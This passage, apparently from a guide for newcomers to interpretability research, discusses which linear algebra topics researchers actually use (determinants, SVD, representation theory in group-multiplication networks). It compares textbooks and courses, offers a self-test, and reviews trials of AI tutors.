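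ARENA's list of core concepts, as the Chinese students adapted it, includes the determinant, perhaps because of this exercise in programming with arrays rather than because students need it for interpretability.

### General fields and quotient spaces

Abstract courses define vector spaces over any field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. Interpretability rarely needs this generality because it depends on lengths and angles, which need real numbers, and sometimes complex ones for eigenvalues. The usual formulas can fail in other fields. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 4, with arithmetic that wraps around at 5, are a field in which the dot product of (1, 2) with itself is 1 + 4 = 0. This nonzero vector would be at a right angle to itself, and projecting onto it would mean dividing by zero.

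A quotient space treats two vectors as the same if they differ by a member of a chosen subspace. Removing a direction d does this in practice, because x and x plus any multiple of d give the same result, so each result corresponds to one member of the quotient space. Similarly, an attention head copies the same thing from two stream vectors that differ only within the 704 or more dimensions that $W_V$ sends to zero. Researchers seldom use the term "quotient space" because the dot product lets them represent each set of equivalent vectors by its shortest vector, which is the one projection produces.

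### Log-determinants and the volume of low-loss regions

Determinants do matter in probability, where the total must be 1 and stretching a distribution must therefore lower its density. A Gaussian, or normal distribution, in n dimensions with average m and covariance matrix Σ has the log-density

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-m)^T \Sigma^{-1}(x-m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

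A researcher might fit one Gaussian to activations from ordinary prompts and another to activations from suspicious prompts, to see which fits a new activation better. Suppose both have average zero in 768 dimensions, with covariance I for ordinary prompts and 4I for suspicious ones. Without the determinant term, the suspicious-prompt Gaussian would score at least as high for every activation, because its first term, the penalty for distance from the average, is a quarter as large. The determinant term lowers its score by 532, so activations near the average count as ordinary.

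The determinant of the 768 × 768 matrix 4I is 4⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁴⁶², which is too large for an ordinary floating-point number. Programs therefore factor the matrix into triangular pieces and add the logarithms of the diagonal entries, as Higham recommends. A covariance matrix estimated from only 500 activations in 768 dimensions has rank at most 499, so its determinant is zero and has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity to the matrix.

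If two Gaussians with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the determinant terms cancel in the log of their density ratio. The squared terms in x cancel too, which leaves a constant plus the dot product of x with $\Sigma^{-1}(m_1 - m_2)$. This is a linear probe, which helps explain why so much work on activations never needs a determinant.

Laplace approximations use a determinant in a similar way. In Bayesian statistics, one compares models partly by how much of their weight space fits the data well. The Laplace approximation treats the loss L near its minimum $w_0$ as a bowl, described by the matrix H of second derivatives. For n data points and d weights, it gives

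$$\int e^{-nL(w)}\,dw \approx e^{-nL(w_0)} \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

A steeper bowl has a larger determinant and a smaller area below any given loss. If H is diagonal, changing its diagonal entries from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1 makes that area a tenth as large.

This formula often fails for neural networks, because H tends to be singular. Take a toy head with two weights, u for output and v for value, and the loss $(uv - 1)^2$. Doubling u and halving v leaves the loss unchanged, so the minimum is a curve instead of a point. At u = v = 1,

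$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0, and the formula divides by zero.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases. It describes how quickly the region with loss below ε shrinks as ε falls. Apart from logarithmic factors, the region's volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where λ is the learning coefficient. An ordinary bowl-shaped loss with two weights has λ = 1, so dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100. The toy head's low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and the same change divides the area by only 10.

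The local learning coefficient is the value of λ near a particular set of trained weights. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues explains it in its appendix. Researchers usually estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights, and the theory relies more on algebraic geometry than on linear algebra. A newcomer needs the determinant mainly to see why the Laplace approximation fails.

### Networks that learn group multiplication

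Research on small networks trained to multiply elements of a group is the clearest case of interpretability work that needs abstract algebra. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the group $S_5$ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must predict ab, the result of doing b and then a.

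A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that combining members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if the only subspaces that every matrix maps into themselves are zero and the whole space. The character of a representation gives the trace of each matrix. The trace doesn't depend on the basis, so a researcher can compute it without knowing which basis a network uses.

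Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each possible answer c by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For example, in addition on a 12-hour clock, a rotation of 30k degrees can represent the number k. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ. For 5 + 9, rotating back by the candidate answer 2 leaves a full turn, which has trace 2, while rotating back by 3 leaves 330 degrees, which has trace 1.73.

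In a network trained on $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five items, Chughtai and colleagues found two representations, called sign and standard. The sign representation assigns each rearrangement 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns each one a 4 × 4 matrix. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which equals the 16 entries in a 4 × 4 matrix plus the single entry in the sign representation. Removing the part of the neuron activations that matched the standard representation of the product ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

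Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and disagreed. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the 1 × 1 sign representation. Instead, most neurons took only a few distinct values, which depended on cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as all the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5.

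The product ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when b sends 1 to some place k and a sends k to 5. In their account, a typical neuron receives one number that depends only on where b sends 1 and another that depends only on what a sends to 5. The two numbers cancel when these two places match, so the neuron detects products that do not send 1 to 5. Twenty-five kinds of neuron, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify the product.

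ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so each neuron misses some of these products. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of negative sums, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the first account doesn't predict this drop.

The logits couldn't settle the dispute because, as representation theory shows, counting cosets and taking traces of matrix products give the same ranking. A 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s can represent a rearrangement of five objects, and its trace counts the objects that stay in place. The standard representation's character is that count minus 1, so the score for a candidate c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. Each such agreement is also a coset that ab and c share.

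Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, largely reconciled the two accounts. Their idea is easiest to picture for $S_4$, the rearrangements of four objects. A suitable set of 3 × 3 matrices rotates and reflects a tetrahedron so that its four corners move just as the objects do. An input to a neuron is the dot product of a fixed direction with the new position of one corner:

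$$f(g) = a \cdot \rho(g)\,b$$

Here a is the fixed direction, b is a corner and g is a rearrangement. This value depends only on where g sends one corner, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues proved that an input with both properties must have this form. For $S_5$, the figure has five corners in four dimensions.

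Their account also explains why networks in the first paper learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs a figure with 5 corners and therefore at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 corners and at least 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 networks without trying every input. With their own explanation, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. With the coset explanation, they couldn't guarantee any accuracy for any network, although they say a looser proof than necessary could be part of the reason. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation couldn't fit, and got results in the same direction.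 Those interventions were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. But Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their own networks.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the theory to make predictions before training. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples quickly but only much later gets new ones right. Their main tool is a formula for a projection matrix:

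$$P = \frac{d}{|G|} \sum_{g} \chi(g)\, R(g)$$

Here d is the size of the representation's matrices, |G| is the number of group members, χ(g) is a real character, and R(g) is the matrix that shows how g rearranges the whole group. The smallest example is a group with two members, one that does nothing and one that swaps two things. Its two representations have characters (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give

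$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are the projections onto the directions of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which appeared earlier as an alternative basis for the plane.

For $S_5$, each embedding coordinate has 120 values, one per rearrangement, and the formula picks out a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to this subspace, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. In networks trained without this constraint, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared length lay in the subspace, compared with 13.3% by chance. When they allowed only representations that can't distinguish all members of the group, accuracy levelled off near a limit they had calculated in advance. With the sign representation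 alone, that limit is 1 in 60, because it can't distinguish the 60 even rearrangements.

The predictions were imperfect, since eight of the 20 unrestricted networks generalised with only 33–58% of their squared length in the subspace. The method also requires a task with a visible group structure. When ordinary features replaced the direct list of group members, the projection worked no better than a random subspace of the same size. No one has found such a structure behind most language tasks, so a newcomer who wants to study language models can leave representation theory until they need it for a project.

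### Theory that researchers don't compute

Researchers may need to understand a concept even if they never compute it. Higham's *What Is the Jordan Canonical Form?* (2022) describes the form as "of little use computationally" in most cases but invaluable for proving and understanding results. Higham takes much the same view of determinants.

Determinants are useful for proving facts about weights, even when nobody computes one. The determinant is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. A square matrix with random, independent Gaussian entries is therefore invertible with probability 1. The same kind of argument shows that a randomly initialised OV matrix in GPT-2 small has rank exactly 64, so a much lower effective rank after training is evidence about what the head learned.

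The Jordan form is also worth recognising, even if you can't compute it, because it explains how the matrix R can have only zero eigenvalues and still have an effect.

Abstract definitions can also show which results depend on arbitrary choices. A student who has learned vector spaces without coordinates is more likely to ask whether a large entry in the residual stream would still be large after a rotation. Dual spaces raise a similar question about comparing probes with steering vectors. In the dispute over groups, researchers needed theory, rather than more data of the same kind, to see that two apparently different algorithms predicted the same logits.

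Writing proofs plausibly trains people to notice hidden assumptions and check whether a conclusion follows, which is useful in interpretability because the field has plenty of misleading evidence. But this isn't a reason to teach the unused topics in particular, since students can practise the same skill on results that researchers use. For example, they can prove that SVD gives the best low-rank approximation, or that a linear classifier can't separate two classes with equal averages. The case for theory is therefore strongest for ideas such as invariance under a change of basis, and weakest for expanding determinants or finding Jordan forms by hand.

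## Do the recommended books and videos teach what is used?

The videos and textbook that newcomers' guides recommend teach only part of what interpretability research uses. The videos, 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra*, have no chapter on SVD or on projection onto a subspace. The textbook, Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, covers both, but late, and it is a proof-based text for a second course. Some less famous courses match interpretability work better.

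### 3Blue1Brown's videos

The series, better known as *Essence of Linear Algebra*, has 16 animated chapters. The first five cover vectors, bases and matrices as transformations of space. Later chapters cover null spaces, nonsquare matrices, dot products, change of basis, eigenvectors and abstract vector spaces. The series includes all four linear algebra topics that Nanda and Smith call essential.

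Four chapters cover topics that interpretability researchers rarely use: one on the determinant, two on cross products and one on Cramer's rule. Berg's review of *Resources for Teaching Linear Algebra* (2003) quotes a contributor who would mention Cramer's rule to a student "only under torture". The cross product takes two vectors in three dimensions and gives a third at a right angle to both. It has no direct counterpart in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where a 766-dimensional subspace is at a right angle to any two independent vectors.

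The determinant chapter is still worth watching, because the usual way to find the eigenvalues of a matrix A is to solve det(A − λI) = 0. The chapter on a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices is easier to skip. If m is half the trace and p is the determinant, the eigenvalues are

$$m \pm \sqrt{m^2 - p}$$

For the earlier matrix M, m is 2.5 and p is 0, so the eigenvalues are 5 and 0. This is a neat shortcut for calculating by hand, but nobody needs to find the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix that way.

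The chapter on dot products and duality is the most useful for work on activations. Duality here means that taking the dot product with a fixed vector is the same as applying a matrix with one row. For example, the matrix (0.6 0.8) sends (2, 1) to 2, the score the sentiment probe gave. But the series has no chapter on orthonormal bases, so a viewer may not know how to remove two directions that aren't perpendicular. It also doesn't teach how to find the strongest input directions of a 64 × 768 matrix, which has no eigenvectors. alfcnz, who teaches deep learning, requires students to watch the series but links to other lectures and blog posts for SVD.

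### Axler's textbook

Axler wrote the book for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. It has nine chapters, over 750 exercises and few applications. The fourth edition is free. In his list of corrections, Axler recommends the PDF dated 9 May 2026 on his site because the publisher's copy lacks the latest fixes.

*Linear Algebra Done Right Solutions* (2024), an independent set of answers to the exercises, follows the book's order and shows where each topic falls:

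| Topic | Place in the fourth edition |
|---|---|
| Null spaces, matrices, quotient spaces, duality | chapter 3 |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | chapter 5 |
| Orthonormal bases, orthogonal complements | chapter 6 |
| SVD and its consequences | sections 7E and 7F |
| Generalised eigenvectors, trace | chapter 8 |
| Determinants | section 9C |

The Jordan form is in chapter 8, although no section title names it. SVD therefore comes before both the Jordan form and determinants, which suits an interpretability researcher. But a reader who starts at the beginning must get through polynomials, invariant subspaces and commuting operators before reaching SVD.

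The edition of *Linear Algebra Done Right* matters too. SVD shared one section with another decomposition in the second edition, according to ProofWiki's *Book:Sheldon Axler/Linear Algebra Done Right/Second Edition*. The fourth edition expands the treatment and covers SVD for maps between two different spaces, while earlier editions covered only maps from a space to itself. Readers need the newer version to apply SVD to a head's $W_V$, which turns 768 numbers into 64.

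Students can finish a course based on this book without covering SVD. Wilson's *MATH 110* notes (2025) list the weekly topics of a summer course that used the fourth edition. The list includes the Jordan form in week 6 and the spectral theorem in week 7, but not SVD. The earlier calculation of the SVD of N relied on the spectral theorem, which is about symmetric matrices, so the class seems to have stopped just before the topic that Nanda mentions first.

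The book's final section, on tensor products, treats tensors as abstract objects. Newcomers need to learn separately how to multiply arrays with several axes in PyTorch, though they might mistake this section for preparation for einsum.

### Why Axler puts determinants last

Axler's objections to determinants concern proofs and teaching. *Down with Determinants!* (1995) criticizes the standard proof that every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvalue. That proof defines a polynomial, det(A − λI), and uses the fact that every nonconstant polynomial has a complex root. Axler considers determinants "difficult, non-intuitive, and often defined without motivation", and thinks a proof that relies on them gives students little insight.

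The alternative starts from a nonzero vector v and applies the matrix repeatedly. In n dimensions, the n + 1 vectors v, Av, A²v and so on up to Aⁿv can't all be independent, so some combination of them is zero. For M and v = (1, 0), the vectors are

$$v = (1, 0), \qquad Mv = (3, 1), \qquad M^2v = (15, 5)$$

Here M²v is 5 times Mv, so M²v − 5Mv = 0. One can factor this like an ordinary polynomial:

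$$M(M - 5I)\,v = 0$$

The vector (M − 5I)v = (−2, 1) is nonzero and M sends it to zero, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Writing the factors in the other order gives (M − 5I)(3, 1) = 0, so (3, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5. The same argument works for any square matrix, though the factors may contain complex numbers.

For a 2 × 2 matrix, using the determinant is just as quick and gives λ² − 5λ = 0, whose roots are the same two eigenvalues. The advantage of Axler's proof is that it shows where the eigenvector comes from.

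The approach was unusual at the time. Axler looked through more than fifty linear algebra textbooks on display at a mathematics conference and found only one that proved the existence of eigenvalues without determinants. Twelve years later, the course page for Harvard University's *Linear Algebra and Differential Equations* (2007) called the article important but said that its alternative "did not catch on". One reason the page gave in favor of determinants was that they provide explicit formulas for inverses and solutions of equations, though it said these formulas are poor ways to compute either.

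That verdict now fits first courses better than second ones, since about 400 institutions have adopted Axler's book. Axler accepts one use for determinants in undergraduate mathematics, the change-of-variables formula for multiple integrals. The determinant in Gaussian densities comes from the same formula.

Axler's book puts determinants last, but it still isn't an applied book. Axler says the central goal of linear algebra is to understand the structure of linear operators, which map a space to itself. Most of a transformer's weight matrices map between different spaces, so much of chapters 5 and 8 doesn't apply to them directly.

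### Why first courses leave out SVD

A first linear algebra course has to serve many kinds of student. In 1993 the Linear Algebra Curriculum Study Group, a group of US mathematicians, recommended making it less abstract and more useful to other departments. The group's core syllabus covered matrix operations, systems of linear equations, determinants, properties of lists of n real numbers, eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and orthogonality, but not SVD.

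Courses still look much like this. Instructors of 64 first courses at highly ranked US and Canadian universities reported which topics they teach. The last column below compares their answers with what interpretability researchers do.

| Topic | Share of first courses | Use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Row reduction | 97% | left to software |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 97% | occasional |
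| Dot products | 92% | constant |
| Determinant formulas | 91% | rare |
| Gram–Schmidt | 64% | for removing several directions |
| Change of basis | 58% | frequent |
| SVD or PCA | 8% | common |

Change of basis may be the most surprising gap. Nearly every newcomers' guide treats it as essential, but two in five of these first courses leave it out, and someone who passed one of those courses could reasonably assume that they had covered the basics.

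This is partly because students mostly calculate by hand. Among the same instructors, 83% put little or no emphasis on programming. Row reduction and determinants work well on paper for 3 × 3 matrices with whole-number entries, but even a 2 × 2 SVD usually involves square roots. The topics also build on each other. Courses usually teach determinants, then eigenvalues, symmetric matrices and $N^TN$ before SVD, and a one-term course tends to run out of time before reaching it. An instructor who lets software find the eigenvectors can skip determinants and reach PCA much sooner.

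The Study Group has since changed its advice. *The Linear Algebra Curriculum Study Group (LACSG 2.0) Recommendations* (Stewart, Axler and colleagues, 2022), which followed a 2018 workshop, proposes teaching linear algebra earlier, without calculus as a prerequisite, and paying more attention to technology and the needs of industry. The revised first course adds linear maps and SVD to the earlier emphasis on matrices, and leaves abstract vector spaces and the Jordan form to a second course. This is close to what the newcomers' guides ask for, although the recommendations were not written with interpretability in mind.

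### Courses closer to the need

*Advanced Linear Algebra*, a course from the University of Texas at Austin, puts SVD near the beginning. Its introduction calls SVD "possibly the most important result in linear algebra", but too advanced for an introductory undergraduate course. The first part covers orthogonality so that students reach SVD as quickly as possible. The second covers linear equations and the effects of rounding errors, and eigenvalues come last.

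This order works because SVD doesn't logically depend on eigenvalues. Let v be a vector of length one for which the output Nv is as long as possible, and let w be any vector of length one at a right angle to v. Turning v towards w by an angle θ gives an output with squared length

$$\lVert Nv \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta + 2\,(Nv \cdot Nw)\sin\theta\cos\theta + \lVert Nw \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

For a small θ, the middle term is about 2θ(Nv · Nw), while the other two change only by multiples of θ². If Nv · Nw were not zero, a small turn in one direction or the other would make the output longer, but v already gives the longest output. So Nv and Nw are perpendicular. Repeating the search among vectors perpendicular to v gives the remaining directions. For the earlier matrix N, the search gives the same two input directions as the eigenvalue calculation.

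Other universities don't consider SVD too advanced for less specialised courses. The University of Georgia tells instructors of its applied linear algebra course that they should certainly cover SVD and least squares. MIT's *6.S084/18.S096 Linear Algebra and Optimization* has one lecture on determinants and a whole part on SVD and its applications. The Texas course is harder than either, but is a good choice for someone who wants to know why a correct formula can give wrong numbers on a computer.

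Gilbert Strang's course 18.065, recorded at MIT in 2018, is for people who already know some linear algebra. MIT OpenCourseWare describes it as reviewing linear algebra with applications to probability, statistics and optimisation, and "above all a full explanation of deep learning". Strang introduces SVD in the sixth lecture and proves in the seventh that it gives the best low-rank approximation.

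Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra* is easier and suits work on activations. It begins with vectors, distances and clustering before introducing matrices. The last third covers least squares, a method of choosing coefficients to minimise the sum of squared errors. One chapter uses least squares to build classifiers, which are the same thing as linear probes. If we label the four made-up true and false statements from the discussion of steering as 1 and −1, least squares returns (1, −1), the direction that separated them perfectly.

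The book uses QR decomposition for its calculations and leaves out eigenvalues, SVD and determinants, so readers will need another source for PCA and for analysing weights. The University of Colorado Boulder's *CSPB 2820* covers very similar topics and adds eigenvalues and singular values.

Judging by chapter titles, Ghrist's *Linear Algebra Essence and Form* (2024), a textbook that prepares engineering students for the mathematics of AI, is the closest match. Two chapters cover orthogonality and its use with data, and the last four cover SVD, PCA, low-rank approximation and neural networks. No chapter title mentions determinants. Newcomers to interpretability can leave the chapters on dynamics and iterative systems, which involve applying the same matrix many times, for later.

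The *Matrix Cookbook*, by Petersen and Pedersen, is a free collection of formulas with almost no explanation, so it is useful only to someone who knows what to look for. For example, it gives the gradient of $x^TQx$, the form that each output of a bilinear MLP takes, as $(Q + Q^T)x$. Such a formula is worth testing on a small case before using it in code. For the earlier matrix R and x = (a, b), $x^TRx$ is 2ab, and both direct differentiation and the formula give the gradient (2b, 2a).

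### What to take, skip and add

None of these resources replaces practice with einsum and real model weights, which ARENA's exercises provide. The table covers only the mathematics.

| Resource | Take | Skip or postpone | Add from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown | matrices as maps, dot products, change of basis, eigenvectors | cross products, Cramer's rule, the 2 × 2 eigenvalue shortcut | orthonormal bases, projection onto subspaces, SVD, PCA |
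| Axler, fourth edition | chapters 1–3, 6 and 7, with parts of 5 as the proofs require | chapters 8 and 9 | worked examples with numbers, PCA |
| *Matrix Cookbook* | single formulas, when needed | reading it from start to finish | explanations and proofs |
| Boyd and Vandenberghe | vectors, distances, QR decomposition, least squares | dynamical systems, constrained and nonlinear least squares | eigenvalues, SVD, PCA |
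| Strang's 18.065 | orthonormal columns, SVD, low-rank approximation | specialised topics in the later lectures | a first course beforehand |
| University of Texas at Austin | orthogonality, SVD, rounding errors | iterative methods, algorithms for eigenvalues | a first course beforehand, PCA |
| Ghrist | orthogonality, SVD, PCA, low-rank approximation | dynamics, iterative systems | QK and OV products |

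## How much should a newcomer learn before starting research?

Nanda advises newcomers to learn the minimum, within his limit of a month, and then start on research projects of one to five days each. He thinks it would be a mistake to spend a year on linear algebra before running an experiment, as a newcomer who worked through several of these courses could easily do. Learners will notice gaps as they work and can go back to fill them, and they will see why a topic matters when a project calls for it. Nanda is happy for people to pause a project for half a day to learn some background.

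The case for studying longer is that people who learn techniques as they need them can run a method but may not notice when it goes wrong. Some research agendas also depend on so much theory that a beginner couldn't understand the questions.

Both sides accept that newcomers will have gaps in their knowledge, but they disagree about whether working on a project will reveal those gaps. That depends on what happens when a newcomer makes a mistake.

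### Which gaps a project exposes

Some mistakes and gaps in knowledge are easy to notice. Multiplying matrices with incompatible shapes stops the program. The learner with the normalisation bug in GPT-2 noticed it because the model performed badly, and learned from finding the cause. Someone who meets the word "eigenvalue" in a paper on copying heads knows what to look up. Nanda's approach works well in these cases, and studying the topics months earlier would have helped little.

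Other mistakes produce a believable answer, so a learner would see no reason to go back to a textbook. In the earlier example, PCA without centring gave a convincing but wrong top direction. The same goes for dividing by the wrong length in a projection, or removing two overlapping directions one after the other. The philosophy students who tried the logit lens could similarly produce results but had no way to judge them.

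Thorough preparation doesn't reliably prevent such errors either. Elhage and colleagues had to correct their diagram of composition scores, and a check on the code would have helped them more than another course. Khan and colleagues eventually compared changes of equal size, which a linear algebra course would rarely teach anyone to do.

It makes sense to learn in advance the topics where mistakes go unnoticed, and leave the rest until a project calls for them. The first group is small enough to fit within Nanda's month. It consists of projection, centring, what a change of basis preserves, and the habit of trying code on a tiny example with a known answer. Nanda counts spotting misleading results among the skills that take weeks to develop, and the first projects he recommends are meant to be thrown away, so an unnoticed error in one of them does little harm. Errors matter much more once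 a newcomer publishes something that others rely on.

### Which projects need more preparation

Nanda suggests first projects such as repeating Marks and Tegmark's truth probes on a newer model and trying to make them fail, or extending a study that found a single direction controlling whether a model refuses a request. Averages, dot products and projections are enough to begin either.

Work on weights needs more preparation, because the researcher has to decide which matrices to multiply before seeing any results. Theoretical work needs the most. For example, in the dispute over networks that learn group multiplication, more measurements of the logits would not have shown a researcher that they needed representation theory.

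That example supports the case for thorough study but is relevant to few newcomers. Nanda, who co-wrote the first paper in the dispute, no longer recommends research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, because he doubts that more detailed findings would apply to real models.

Singular learning theory is a more active example. Jesse Hoogland directs Timaeus, an organisation that studies the theory. According to a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training while already a MATS scholar. People can evidently move towards theory after starting research, although the profile doesn't mention how much mathematics Hoogland already knew.

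| Project | Learn before starting | Learn when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a probing or steering study on another model | averages, dot products, projection, centring | SVD, eigenvalues |
| Erase a concept and measure the effect | the same, plus orthonormal bases and covariance | the proof behind LEACE |
| Study attention heads through their weights | matrix products, rank, change of basis, SVD | eigenvalues |
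| Develop theory about learning or group structure | proofs and the theory's own prerequisites | most interpretability software |

### A self-test

Seven of these nine questions are based on topics or exercises from HDU CS Wiki, Nanda and Smith, and Nanda's 2025 guide. The last two cover projection and cosine similarity, which those lists leave out.

1. *A is n × m and B is m × l. What is the largest possible rank of AB, and why do attention heads reach this limit?* It is the smallest of n, m and l. For an OV matrix in GPT-2 small that is m = 64, the length of a value vector, and the rank usually equals it. A lecture on rank from Stanford offers a helpful picture: the rank is the length of the shortest vector that could carry everything the output needs to know about the input. A researcher who doesn't know the limit might report the OV matrix's 704 zero singular values as a discovery about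 what the head learned, when the architecture guarantees them.

2. *Why can't a useful network consist only of linear maps?* One linear map followed by another is itself a linear map, so a hundred layers could do no more than one matrix. Forgetting this leads people to multiply an MLP layer's two matrices together and study the product. Take a layer with two ReLU neurons that read a number x with weights 1 and −1, and write with weights 1 and 1. Its output is the absolute value of x, but the product of its matrices is 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the layer does nothing.

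3. *What does a change of basis preserve?* Any invertible change preserves rank and, for a map from a space to itself, eigenvalues. Lengths, angles and singular values stay the same only under a rotation or reflection. This matters when people rescale each activation coordinate before training a probe. Suppose they divide the first coordinate by 10 and the probe learns the weights (1, 1). In the original coordinates those weights are (0.1, 1), and anyone who forgets to convert them gives the first coordinate ten times too much influence.

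4. *Why does every matrix have an SVD?* For any matrix N, the product $N^TN$ is square and symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which serve as the input directions. If v and w are two of them, and w has eigenvalue λ, their outputs are perpendicular as well:

   $$(Nv) \cdot (Nw) = v^T N^T N w = \lambda\,(v \cdot w) = 0$$

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, including a matrix of random numbers. A newcomer who doesn't realize this may take a tidy set of singular directions as evidence that the model learned them.

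5. *How does a low-rank matrix differ from a full-rank one?* A full-rank square matrix has an inverse, so its output determines its input. A low-rank matrix sends some nonzero vectors to zero, so different inputs can give the same output. Suppose a researcher swaps one activation for another and a head's value vector stays the same. It would be wrong to conclude that the two activations contain the same information, since they may differ in the 704 or more dimensions that the head can't read.

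6. *What do eigenvalues reveal about a map?* They are the factors by which it stretches the directions that it doesn't turn. A researcher who kept only heads with large eigenvalues would throw out any that behave like the earlier matrix R, which moves information without copying it.

7. *Two components each add an amount to a logit, and each amount has a variance of 1 across prompts. What is the variance of the sum?* It is 2 if the amounts are uncorrelated, 4 if they are always equal and 0 if they always cancel. Adding the variances without checking could make two components look like the most important in the model when together they have no effect.

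8. *What remains of (4, 3) after removing the direction of (1, 2)?* The dot product is 10 and the squared length of (1, 2) is 5, so the projection is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4) and the remainder is (2, −1). Taking the dot product of the remainder with (1, 2) gives zero, which confirms the answer. Without that one-line check, a researcher may conclude that a model doesn't need a direction that is still partly there.

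9. *Two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Do they represent similar things?* Not necessarily. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have this similarity, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. Activations from one layer often share a large average, so a researcher who doesn't subtract it could report that a model treats opposite concepts alike.

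Failing question 6 is no reason to delay a steering project. Failing question 8 or 9 is, but either takes an afternoon to fix.

### Learning with AI models

Nanda suggests giving a language model the text of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and having it write exercises that test the learner's intuitions about transformers. He also recommends having it criticise the learner's own summaries. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that people are often too passive, asking for a summary of a paper and then finding it very hard to tell whether they have understood it.

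Models' feedback also tends to be too flattering. Nanda gets around this by telling the model that someone else wrote the summary and wants harsh criticism. He advises using a chatbot only as a tutor for ARENA's coding exercises and never pasting in its code.

Learners can compare the model's exercises with ones that people wrote. Transformer Circuits, the website where Elhage and colleagues published their paper, has a set on building attention heads by hand. In one exercise, the learner writes the query and key matrices for a head that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, as an induction head does. Someone who can do this understands the QK product well enough to use it.

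Recent trials of AI tutors have produced results that seem to conflict on whether the tutors help. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer a tutor based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

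Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the opposite result from a Google DeepMind trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers of 1,763 junior secondary students were asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Google makes Gemini and helped run the trial, but the researchers registered their plans in advance.

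The Maryland result is weaker evidence against AI tutors than it looks. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those users had just one session. If the whole drop had come from users, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations each, which is hard to believe. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the tool set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one.

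The record of what students asked for is more useful to a self-taught learner. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work, so the Maryland trial hardly tested the kind of use Nanda recommends.

Neither group of students much resembles people teaching themselves interpretability, who are usually adults who chose the subject and have no teacher or exam. The students in Sierra Leone were children in teacher-led lessons, and the undergraduates were taking courses across many subjects for a grade. Neither trial measured whether anyone became better at research.

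*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested a setting closer to self-study, in which 334 university students prepared for an exam from a textbook. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first, so always struggling alone before asking for help may be too strict a rule.

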